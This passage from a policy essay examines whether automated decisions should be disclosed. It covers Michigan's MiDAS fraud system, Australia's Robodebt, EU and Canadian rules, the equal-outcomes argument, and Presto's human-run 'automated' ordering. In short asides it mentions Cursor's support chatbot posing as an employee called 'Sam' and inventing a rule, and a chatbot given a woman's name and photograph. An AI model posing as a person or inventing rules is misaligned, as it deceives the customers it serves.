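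If few users appeal, it may be because the platform makes it hard. In October 2025 the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over its systems for reporting content and challenging decisions. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of Meta's promises binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has four months to put its reporting tool within two clicks of a post, down from 11 to 20. According to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), the deal spares Meta a fine but doesn't solve other problems, such as wrongful account suspensions.

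If the changes work, Meta will probably get more reports and complaints. Its reversal rate could then rise because wronged users who used to give up now complain, or fall because more people with weak cases complain. Either could happen even if Meta makes as many mistakes as before.

Someone who reports a post as illegal has to explain why it is illegal, and most users lack the legal knowledge to do that, as Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They gave some of their 450 participants an AI assistant to help with reports. An assistant that suggested a single legal category could make people's explanations worse than having no help. When the AI's advice was wrong, people chose the right category more often with an assistant that set out arguments for and against several options.

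Even among the decisions that users challenge, a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. The user may have added context that neither software nor a person could have known, or the platform may restore borderline posts because that is cheaper than arguing. The platform also reviews its own decisions, so a low reversal rate may only mean that its reviewers rarely disagree with the software.

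To measure error, someone has to recheck a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody challenged. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, but the platforms do the measuring themselves. An outside auditor could draw the sample instead. Each decision is already marked to show how far it was automated, so the auditor could also compare software's errors with people's.

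## Benefit systems that dropped human review in Michigan and Australia

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) find claimants guilty of fraud. Staff later rechecked 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed and reversed about 70% of them. An auditor of online platforms would also have to recheck decisions that nobody had challenged. In Australia, the national welfare department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts through a scheme known as Robodebt. Both agencies based accusations on averaged wages, took staff out of the process and left the accused to prove the software wrong.

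### How MiDAS decided who was a fraud

The agency was short of money when it ordered the system. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

Until then, examiners had decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. Their questionnaire gave facts about the suspected fraud, and claimants wrote their answers by hand. The fullest account of the system that replaced this process is *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Five claimants had sued agency staff and the companies that helped to create MiDAS.

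One of those companies, the consultancy CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. The agency let the software decide cases, but in CSG's design the software would only have proposed a decision for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would already have made it easier to agree with the software.

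MiDAS began by comparing the wages that employers reported with what claimants had reported. Employers often gave only a total for the quarter, and the agency spread that total evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked through April and lost the job in May could therefore appear to have worked until the end of June. In the file of Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, the agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. (Cole later admitted fraud in a deal with the agency during bankruptcy proceedings.)

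When the software found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. It treated a missing answer as proof of deliberate fraud, and did the same with certain multiple-choice answers, even from people who also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The software, which the judge called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", had no means of assessing intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

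The software usually made its decisions at night. It then sent the notices, billed claimants for the overpaid amount plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and took the money from their tax refunds if they did not pay. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

### What claimants were told

The new questionnaire contained less information than the one it replaced. According to a 2021 ruling in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), the new form mentioned only a "question of eligibility and/or qualification" and did not describe the evidence. The old form had included a warning that the agency would find fraud if people didn't reply, but the new one referred only to a decision based on "available information".

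After a finding of fraud, claimants got two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them. The other accused them of deliberately misleading the agency, without giving any grounds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

Many people did not see these documents in time. The agency posted some in online accounts that claimants had no reason to open once their benefits had ended, and mailed others to old addresses. Patti Jo Cahoo, who stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted in her account in May 2014. A year later it demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She admitted sometimes deleting the agency's emails, but those emails only asked her to check her account.

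Replying in time did not always help either. Grant Bauserman, whose case is described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), was told in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before dealing with his protest. In September the agency conceded that he had done nothing wrong, and it later returned the money.

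### How often the software was wrong

The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the state's first review, which covered only some of the cases that the software had decided alone. Staff found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades, a union newspaper. The claimants in the federal lawsuit attributed the 93% figure to an Auditor General's report, but their lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced one and that they had relied on news articles.

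The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives more reliable figures from the state's full review. Of the 62,784 cases reviewed, the software had decided 40,195 alone, and staff reversed 85% of those findings. The software had passed the other 22,589 to an investigator, and staff reversed 44% of those.

The gap doesn't measure the value of human review exactly, because the software may have sent investigators a different kind of case. Still, 44% is a very high error rate for decisions in which a person took part. Staff used the same decision rules as the software, including the one that treated a failure to respond as fraud, so they could repeat its mistakes. In an earlier count of such cases, reported in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing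 insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the reversals.

A claimant could still owe money after the agency reversed its finding. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. However, the agency had accused these people itself, and it reversed many of the findings because employers would not supply weekly wages, so it is unclear whether those claimants were overpaid at all.

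Missing data made the problems worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the Detroit Free Press obtained records of a major fault in how the agency imported data into MiDAS, and that this fault often left the software without information it needed.

Claimants who appealed usually won something. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. But appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about one in fourteen. If the state had reviewed only the appealed cases, it would have left almost all of the wrong findings in place.

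### The lawsuits and the settlement

Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the software was finding fraud too often. The next month the US Department of Labor, which funds state unemployment agencies, warned her that an automated system may not make such decisions. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken the regulations. Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings that rest only on a discrepancy found by a computer.

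A separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement under which the state suspended collections and reviewed the automated findings. Bauserman sued for damages in state court, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can claim money from the state for this kind of violation of their constitutional rights. Three months later the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. A judge gave it final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

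About 3,200 people shared the $20 million settlement, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). That is roughly $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. The state says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves, Michigan Public (2023) reported.

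The federal case went less well for claimants. In 2021 the trial judge ruled that the questionnaires and fraud notices were too vague to let anyone answer the accusation, and that adding a basic reason would have placed little burden on the state. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeals court cleared the two supervisors still in the case. It held that the four remaining claimants had been offered several protections before they lost any benefits, and had not shown a breach of clearly established law. The 2021 ruling on the questionnaires and notices therefore now carries less weight.

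The case also shows how hard it can be to establish whether a person took part. The companies argued that agency examiners, not MiDAS, had decided at least four of the five cases. An agency witness agreed that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's. But her file had the word "batch", the system's label for an automatic step, next to decisions that took seconds and were logged between 8pm and 1am. If the agency's own witness could misread the file, Mendyk could hardly have known from a letter whether a person had decided her case.

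### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, which compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax office records, going back to 2010. Previously, officers had investigated mismatches and could require an employer or a bank to hand over records. Under Robodebt, software raised a debt if the recipient did not explain the difference.

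Welfare payments in Australia depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office figure covered a whole year. The department divided that figure evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year the worker has no income and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified version of the rules, recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

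| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | Nothing | A$5,850 |

The method gives the right answer for somebody who earned the same amount all year, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

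To clear the debt, the worker would have to find payslips or bank statements that might be several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand the same documents itself. Instead, the department shifted the burden of proof to people with much less power to get the evidence and gave them few ways to ask why it thought they owed money.

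The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose that the department would use income averaging to calculate debts, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Officials at another department had warned in early 2015 that the scheme might need a change in the law.

The government abandoned debts based only on averaging in November 2019, and a court ruled against the scheme that month. By then the department had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Mortgage Business gives a larger figure of A$1.73 billion, which counts all the unlawful debts, including money that recipients never paid. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts.

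A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It also criticised the privacy regulator and the ombudsman, two of the bodies that might have stopped the scheme. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported the commission's finding that the software could only follow fixed rules, whatever data it received.

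### What a notice would have changed

Claimants in both countries might have received a decision notice with wording such as "a computer made this decision and no member of staff has checked it", but that would have addressed only one of the things that went wrong.

| What went wrong | Where | Would that sentence have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency averaged wages | Both | Only if it also described the averaging |
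| It counted silence as fraud | Michigan | No, people needed a warning before the deadline |
| Its software lacked data | Michigan | A little, by prompting people to check their records |
| It did not give reasons for the accusation | Michigan | No, people needed to know the evidence |
| Its letters went unread | Michigan | No, the sentence would have gone unread with them |
| Nobody checked the case | Both | Yes, people would have had grounds to demand a check |

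The obvious objection to a duty of notice is that the harm came from the errors, not from the failure to disclose the automation, and this is largely right. A Robodebt letter clearly labelled as automated would still have unlawfully demanded money that the warehouse worker did not owe. An accurate system would have ruined far fewer lives, even if nobody had been told it was automated.

Robodebt is also evidence that public knowledge may not be enough. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept it going for nearly three more years. In Michigan, a state report had openly described MiDAS as designed to run "without human intervention".

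But the silence helped the errors last. Few accused people in Michigan appealed, although most who did won something. More would have had reason to appeal if they had known the evidence against them and known that nobody had looked at it. Experiments on appeals mostly measure what people say they would do, so nobody knows how many more would have appealed. More appeals would also have required more judges, since the backlog had already passed 26,000 cases in April 2015.

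Notifying the right officials of the change would probably have helped more than adding a sentence to a letter. The Labor Department objected to automated fraud findings once it reviewed them in 2015, two years after they began. If Michigan had been required to announce beforehand that examiners would no longer decide these cases, the department could have objected before the first automated finding. If the Australian proposal had mentioned averaging, Cabinet could have asked whether it was legal. Neither outcome is certain, because Moffet-Massey disputed the federal rules and some Australian officials already knew of the legal doubts.

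### The European rules and the nominal reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers both automated decisions and telling people about them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts that require such decisions, explicit consent, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

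Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to disclose that it makes such automated decisions, meaningfully explain the logic and describe the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. The organisation gives the Article 13 notice when it collects the data, which may be long before it decides anything.

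The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an agency could have a clerk click "approve" on every case and argue that neither the ban nor the duty to inform applies. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture doesn't count as human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Courts have looked at what the human reviewer does. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

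The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a customer a loan after SCHUFA gave a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". TLT, a law firm, explains that otherwise nobody would have had to tell the customer how the score worked, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would not have been obliged to say. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected by it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

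The ruling narrows the loophole but doesn't close it. It is unclear whether a bank that rejects 70% of low scorers "draws strongly" on the score, and a rejected customer has no way of knowing the percentage. The ruling also concerned two companies, while in Michigan the software and the investigators belonged to the same agency. A European court would probably still have given little weight to the investigators' involvement, because they had to treat silence as fraud.

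A second ruling, in February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she went to court to learn why. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand which of their data such a check used and how.

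A Robodebt recipient with that right could have asked how the department had calculated the debt, and to answer properly, the department would have had to disclose that it had divided a year's income by 26. But the right would have helped only if the recipient asked and the decision counted as automated. Once it applies, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will cover benefit decisions in which software only assists.

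### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers partial as well as full automation, which avoids the argument about nominal reviewers. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments, but not companies.

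Before a decision, the department must announce that software will make all or part of it, in every channel where it offers the service. Afterwards it must explain the decision and tell people how to challenge it. The government reviews the directive regularly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* contains the draft text from the fourth review, which keeps the duty to announce. The secretariat planned to publish the new version in late spring 2025.

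Like Colorado's notice, Canada's can stay the same after officers stop taking part in decisions. But Canadian departments must also publish an assessment of each system's impact before they start using it, and update it when the system's function changes. If a department stopped having officers review benefit refusals, the new assessment should show that. This is almost a notice of the change, though journalists and advocacy groups are much more likely to read it than claimants are.

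### Australia's privacy policies

From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to the law firm Corrs (2026), this duty applies when a computer program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to making it, the program uses someone's personal information, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

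The duty covers every such decision made from that date, even if the organisation collected the data years earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, consulted on the details in May and June and promised guidance by September (MinterEllison, 2026). Organisations that break the Privacy Act's transparency rules risk penalties of up to A$66,000.

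According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a policy must list the kinds of personal information that programs use. It must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone separately from those in which they only play a substantial part. If an agency removes its reviewers, it has to move the decision from one list to the other. But people would notice the change only by comparing the old policy with the new one, and few people read these policies.

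The royal commission had gone further, recommending that government departments explain on their websites, in plain language, how their automated decisions work and let outside experts examine the rules, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Under the new duty, a scheme like Robodebt would have to disclose that a program raised debts using tax records, but not that it averaged people's income.

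## Does automation matter if the results are equal?

MiDAS and Robodebt harmed people mainly because their decisions were wrong, so they are weak evidence against automating a service that goes on working as well as it did with staff. The equal-outcomes claim is about services of that kind. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who use a service care about its results.
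2. The automated service gives the same results as the human one.
3. Notice of the automation therefore brings them no benefit.
4. Notice has costs.
5. So the law should not require it.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because a rule that imposes a burden and helps nobody is a bad rule. Many ordinary businesses already automate work without announcing it. A bakery that buys a machine to knead its dough doesn't put a sign in the window, and customers who like the bread as much as before would be puzzled to see one.

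### Why a notice might do harm

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider oppose most laws that make businesses give people information. In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011), they argued that such laws fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often hurt the people they are meant to protect. Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

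On this view, an AI notice makes people slightly less likely to read more important information. Someone who opens a bank account online already clicks past a cookie banner, a privacy policy and pages of terms, and one more label makes them less likely to read the line about overdraft fees. A notice can also take the place of a better rule. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urged policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then ask what would help. Michigan's legislators could have required a sentence about computers on every fraud letter and considered the problem solved.

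The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that the two professors overreach and ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work. An identity notice is also unlike fine print, because it is one sentence long and arrives while the customer can still act on it. In the loan-call experiment, more than half of the customers hung up after the chatbot identified itself, so they had noticed the disclosure.

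Those calls, in which the chatbot lost most of its sales because of the notice, are also the best evidence that prejudice against machines makes notices harmful. Missing a purchase may not hurt a customer, but if a clinic's software read scans more accurately than its doctors, a patient who refused it because of a notice would be worse off.

But fatigue and prejudice can't both do much harm through the same notice. Customers who have stopped paying attention to it won't hang up when they hear it, so the company loses no sales. Prejudice could give way to fatigue as notices become common, in which case the lost sales would be temporary.

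Another objection is that critics hold machines to a standard they never apply to people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, raised it against demands that software explain its decisions. Nobody can see a loan officer's reasoning either. The officer may dislike an applicant within seconds and later give a respectable reason for the decision, sincerely believing it. If regulators demand more openness from software than from the officer, they may keep software out of the fields where it could do the most good.

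A defender of quiet automation can also argue that the shop need not tell customers about the switch to software, since it never told them when its refund clerk was new, tired or in a bad mood, any of which might affect a refund more. But Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to an explanation of automated decisions, so long as it requires the kind of reasons people give each other. Few people will use such a right if they don't know that a machine made the decision.

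In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that human decisions are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer, because human minds work alike and change slowly, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change fast. Hill's main examples are fears of human extinction and of new, better hidden forms of racism, but the point also applies to a refund desk. A manager knows from experience how clerks go wrong, for instance by siding with polite customers, but wouldn't think to check whether software was rejecting every claim that came with a dark photograph.

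Hill asserts this difference without measuring it. Software also has an advantage over clerks, because an operator can run it on 10,000 old cases overnight and see where it fails. Whether the double-standard charge succeeds therefore depends partly on how much the operator has tested the software.

### When equal averages hide unequal errors

Suppose a refund service handles 1,000,000 cases a year and gets 20,000 of them wrong, both before and after automation. The clerks' mistakes were spread evenly across all customers, but the software's mistakes all fall on a group of 40,000, perhaps people who write their claims in a second language.

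| | Clerks | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000,000 cases | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Average error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors within the group of 40,000 | 800 | 20,000 |
| Error rate within the group | 2% | 50% |
| Error rate for everyone else | 2% | 0% |

The company can truthfully announce that the results are equal overall, even though they have improved for 960,000 customers and refunds for the other 40,000 have become a matter of chance. Robodebt's errors were similarly concentrated on people with irregular work.

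People also make mistakes that fall on one group, but one person can do only limited damage. Suppose one of fifty clerks wrongly refused every claim from that group. If the clerks shared the cases evenly, about 800 people would lose their refunds, compared with all 40,000 if software had the same fault.

A random sample of 1,000 cases could be enough to find the problem. It would contain about 20 errors under either system, and about 40 cases from second-language customers. The auditor would expect one error among those 40 cases with the clerks and 20 with the software. But an auditor who hasn't thought to check second-language customers separately, or has no record of who they are, would see only the overall error rate of 2%.

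### Who checks that the results are equal

Usually only the operator can compare the automated service with the one it replaced. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both gave favourable accounts of their automation and later had to revise them.

Even a careful company can get the comparison wrong. Suppose clerks make mistakes in 2% of cases and the software makes them in 2.5%, a quarter more. If the company rechecks 1,000 cases from each, a standard statistical test will miss the difference about nine times in ten. It would need to recheck about 14,000 from each for an 80% chance of detecting it. A manager who stops at 1,000 and reports no significant difference may sincerely believe the services are equal.

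The comparison also goes out of date. If an update raised the error rate from 2% to 3% in a service with 100,000 cases a month, it would produce 1,000 extra mistakes every month until somebody measured again. By then there might be no staffed service left to compare it with. RATP could compare driven and driverless trains on line 1 because it ran both for more than a year, but few companies keep a staffed refund department running just for this purpose. Britain's "careful and competent" benchmark for self-driving cars avoids this problem because regulators can still apply it when few people drive.

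A company that wants to keep its automation quiet can't publicly prove that outcomes are equal, because publishing a comparison between its staff and its software would reveal that the software now does the work. It could show its figures to a regulator in confidence, but for something like shop refunds there may be no regulator that wants to see them.

### Mistakes that nobody appeals

The claim that notice brings no benefit assumes that customers get the same results whether or not they know about the automation. That may be false if notice changes how many people appeal. The number of errors left after appeals is

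uncorrected errors = N × e × (1 − a × c)

where N is the number of cases, e the error rate, a the share of errors that customers appeal, and c the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose a service decides 100,000 cases with an error rate of 2%, and half of the appeals against its mistakes succeed. It makes 2,000 mistakes. If customers appeal 10% of them, 100 are corrected and 1,900 remain. If a notice raises the appeal rate to 20%, 1,800 remain. Two services with the same error rate would then leave their customers with different results because only one gave notice.

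No published experiment seems to have measured how much a notice raises real appeals, so the jump from 10% to 20% is only an illustration. But the benefit of a notice depends heavily on the size of the mistakes it helps correct. In this example, each percentage point added to the appeal rate corrects ten mistakes. If each is worth the €42 missing from the lamp refund, customers gain €420 in total, which hardly justifies a law. If each is a demand like the one Michigan sent Patti Jo Cahoo, for $35,475 including the penalty, the people affected gain about $355,000.

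The formula leaves out people who appeal against correct decisions and win. Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, writes in Psyche that, for example, wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades might lodge most of the objections, and flawed human reviewers might raise the grades. Appeals would then increase the number of errors.

Suppose 1% of correctly treated customers appeal if they aren't told the service is automated, and 2% appeal if they are. The total number of wrong results then depends on how often reviewers wrongly grant these appeals.

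| Groundless appeals that succeed | Wrong results without notice | Wrong results with notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| 2% | 1,920 | 1,839 |
| 10% | 1,998 | 1,996 |

At 10%, the notice doubles the work of the appeals desk and achieves almost nothing. A shop may not mind giving a few undeserved refunds, but an exam board or a benefit office would mind upholding undeserved appeals.

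Better software may also be a cheaper way to get the same improvement. If the appeal rate stays at 10%, reducing the error rate from 2% to 1.9% leaves 1,805 uncorrected errors, almost as few as if appeals doubled. But an operator has to know where the software goes wrong before it can fix it, and successful appeals are one way to find out.

### Reasons that do not depend on results

Some people would object to quiet automation even if every result were identical, partly because they consider it deceptive. Cursor's customers believed that an employee called "Sam" had written to them, which would have been false even if the answer had been right. Defenders reply that silence is not a lie and that the company never promised anyone a person. That defense works for refund software that sends a payment without implying that a person is involved, but not for a chatbot that the company has given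 a woman's name and photograph.

The deception argument therefore supports a ban on posing as a person more than a general duty of notice. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should always answer explicitly when a user asks whether it is human. People who want to stay immersed in a conversation with an AI character can choose not to ask. The paper presents this as an addition to other kinds of transparency. Those are still needed because the proposal, like Utah's rule for sellers, helps only people who are suspicious enough to ask.

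Another reason is that customers may want to choose who or what serves them. But companies don't owe people every fact that might change their minds, and some preferences deserve no protection. For example, hardly anyone would want companies to label staff by ethnicity to please the Turkish customers who were more satisfied with employees from the ethnic majority.

Avoiding a machine is different, because hanging up on a chatbot doesn't insult an employee. The preference may still rest on a mistake, such as the belief that software can't handle dates. A company can correct that by showing customers how accurate the software is, without hiding that it uses it. Choice is also a weaker reason for disclosure when people have no alternative. A benefit claimant can't go to a rival office, so a notice gives them no choice unless it comes with a way to reach a person.

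Some people also value a person's attention for its own sake. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had an AI program interview 15 students by voice about their use of AI tools. A researcher then asked the students what the interview had been like. The median answer was 18.4 words long with the program and 18.6 with the researcher, although the two conversations covered different subjects. Judging the program by answer length alone would not have revealed a problem.

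But the program rarely asked anyone to expand on an answer, and some students said they hadn't felt the need to go into depth. Several brought up job interviews without prompting and took automation as a sign of how much an employer cares. One thought an AI interview would mean that "the company didn't have time to sit down". Others preferred the program to a person. Five felt more comfortable or more willing to share, and a student who spoke English as a second language liked that it never seemed confused. The group was small, and the students were guessing about job interviews, since they had not just been through one.

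Customers can lose something when a service is automated, even if they never find out. Suppose a hospital sends a family a letter after a death, saying how sorry the staff are. If software wrote it and nobody at the hospital read it, the letter may still comfort the family, but they wanted to know that somebody was sorry, and perhaps nobody was. The same concern applies to serious apologies and perhaps to a rejection after a long job interview, but hardly to a partial refund for a lamp.

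Workers who lose their jobs have a stake too, however good the service that replaces them. Defenders of quiet automation can reply that every labour-saving machine displaces somebody, and that the company should tell its workers, as RATP did years in advance, rather than its customers. This is mostly right, because a label on a chat window doesn't help someone who has already lost their job. Still, some customers would pay a little more to a shop that keeps its staff, and they can do so only if they know which shops those are.

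### Services sold as automated but run by people

Reversing the case is a good way to test these reasons. Presto, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking.

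People entered every order in the first version built on Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022. Software transcribed the driver's words, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and typed in the order. Software then read a confirmation aloud. In a more advanced version that Presto piloted from June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

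Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only intervention by the restaurant's own staff. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC found that Presto had misled investors, and the company agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

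The order is about investors and doesn't accuse Presto of misleading customers. By the equal-outcomes claim, customers had no complaint, since they received their food. Yet the investors, who may never have visited one of the restaurants, cared a great deal about who took the orders. If a worker has to type every order, costs rise with each new restaurant, and an investor who doesn't know this will misjudge what the company is worth. Customers can have the same kind of reason to care how a service works, because that affects how it is likely to fail in the future.

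Amazon's Just Walk Out system is a less clear case. Shoppers take what they want and leave, while cameras and sensors work out the bill. In spring 2024 a story spread that people in India were secretly doing the work. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* explained that this was a distortion of its own report from the previous year, which said that in mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India labelled footage to train the system and double-checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged both tasks. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales at that time, against a target of 20 to 50.

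Amazon denied that the system relied on people watching remotely. It said that staff labelled data to improve the software and did not watch live video to produce receipts, and that human reviewers were common in AI systems. Both accounts could be true if staff looked at recorded clips of doubtful purchases. Under the definition used here, it matters whether they checked those purchases before the shopper got a bill, and neither account makes that clear. Amazon said in January 2026 that it was closing its Fresh and Go shops (Parrish, 2026, *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI*), but by 2024 it had also put the system in more than 140 shops run by other companies.

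If customers may choose between a person and a machine, those who prefer a machine should also be told when a person is involved. Someone buying diarrhoea medicine in a shop without a cashier may have gone there to avoid being seen, and would want to know that a stranger might look at the footage. The deception argument also applies to hidden human involvement, since a driver who thinks only software is listening may say things in the car that they wouldn't say to a person.

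Presto's customers had a person's attention all along, and it is hard to believe that any of them would feel better served if they learned this. This suggests that personal attention matters only when people hope for more than a correct order. The workers' stake also looks different, because they kept their jobs while the company credited software with their work.

### What each remedy would have fixed

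Rules about automation could require any of the three kinds of notice, published performance figures, or a route to a human. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. Huq instead suggested a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would let anyone subject to a machine's decision insist that the machine meet a proper standard.

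| Remedy | Where it would have helped | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | Cursor's customers would have doubted "Sam" | Michigan and Australia, where people received letters and forms, not conversation |
| Decision notice | Accused people in Michigan would have had grounds to demand a check | Cursor, where "Sam" answered a question and decided no one's case |
| Change notice | Federal officials could have objected to MiDAS before it accused anyone | Paris, where passengers could see that the driver had gone |
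| Published performance | Separate figures for hard cases could have exposed Klarna's fall in quality earlier | CADA, where the objection was to deception |
| Route to a human | An employee could have corrected Cursor's invented rule | Michigan, where investigators followed the same rules as the software |
| Well-calibrated machine decision | Averaged wages would have failed a serious test in both benefit systems | CADA, where a more accurate machine would have misled listeners just as much |

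An identity notice is the easiest of these to provide, and its effect depends on what else it contains. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the notice that weakened the chatbot's influence was the one that showed people the chatbot's instructions. If a shop has told its complaints chatbot to offer the smallest refund first, a notice that says only "you are talking to AI" leaves out that instruction, which is what the customer most needs to know.

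Decision notices have a similar weakness. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fair procedures and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on helping people understand why the decision is correct. Under that rule, the shop would have to show the customer why it thinks the scratch was not there before delivery. Michigan's agency would have had to produce a claimant's wages for each week, and in the many cases where it didn't have them, it could not have sent the accusation. This is far more demanding than adding a sentence that says a computer made the decision, and it would protect people just as well from a careless clerk.

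A change notice has the most effect when it reaches someone who can stop the change. The public rarely can, but a federal department that pays for the service can, and a union sometimes can.

Presto's published 95% figure looked precise but misled people because the company had chosen what to count. A useful performance figure needs a definition from outside the company and somebody to check it. It also has to show results separately for different groups of customers, or it will miss a case like that of the 40,000.

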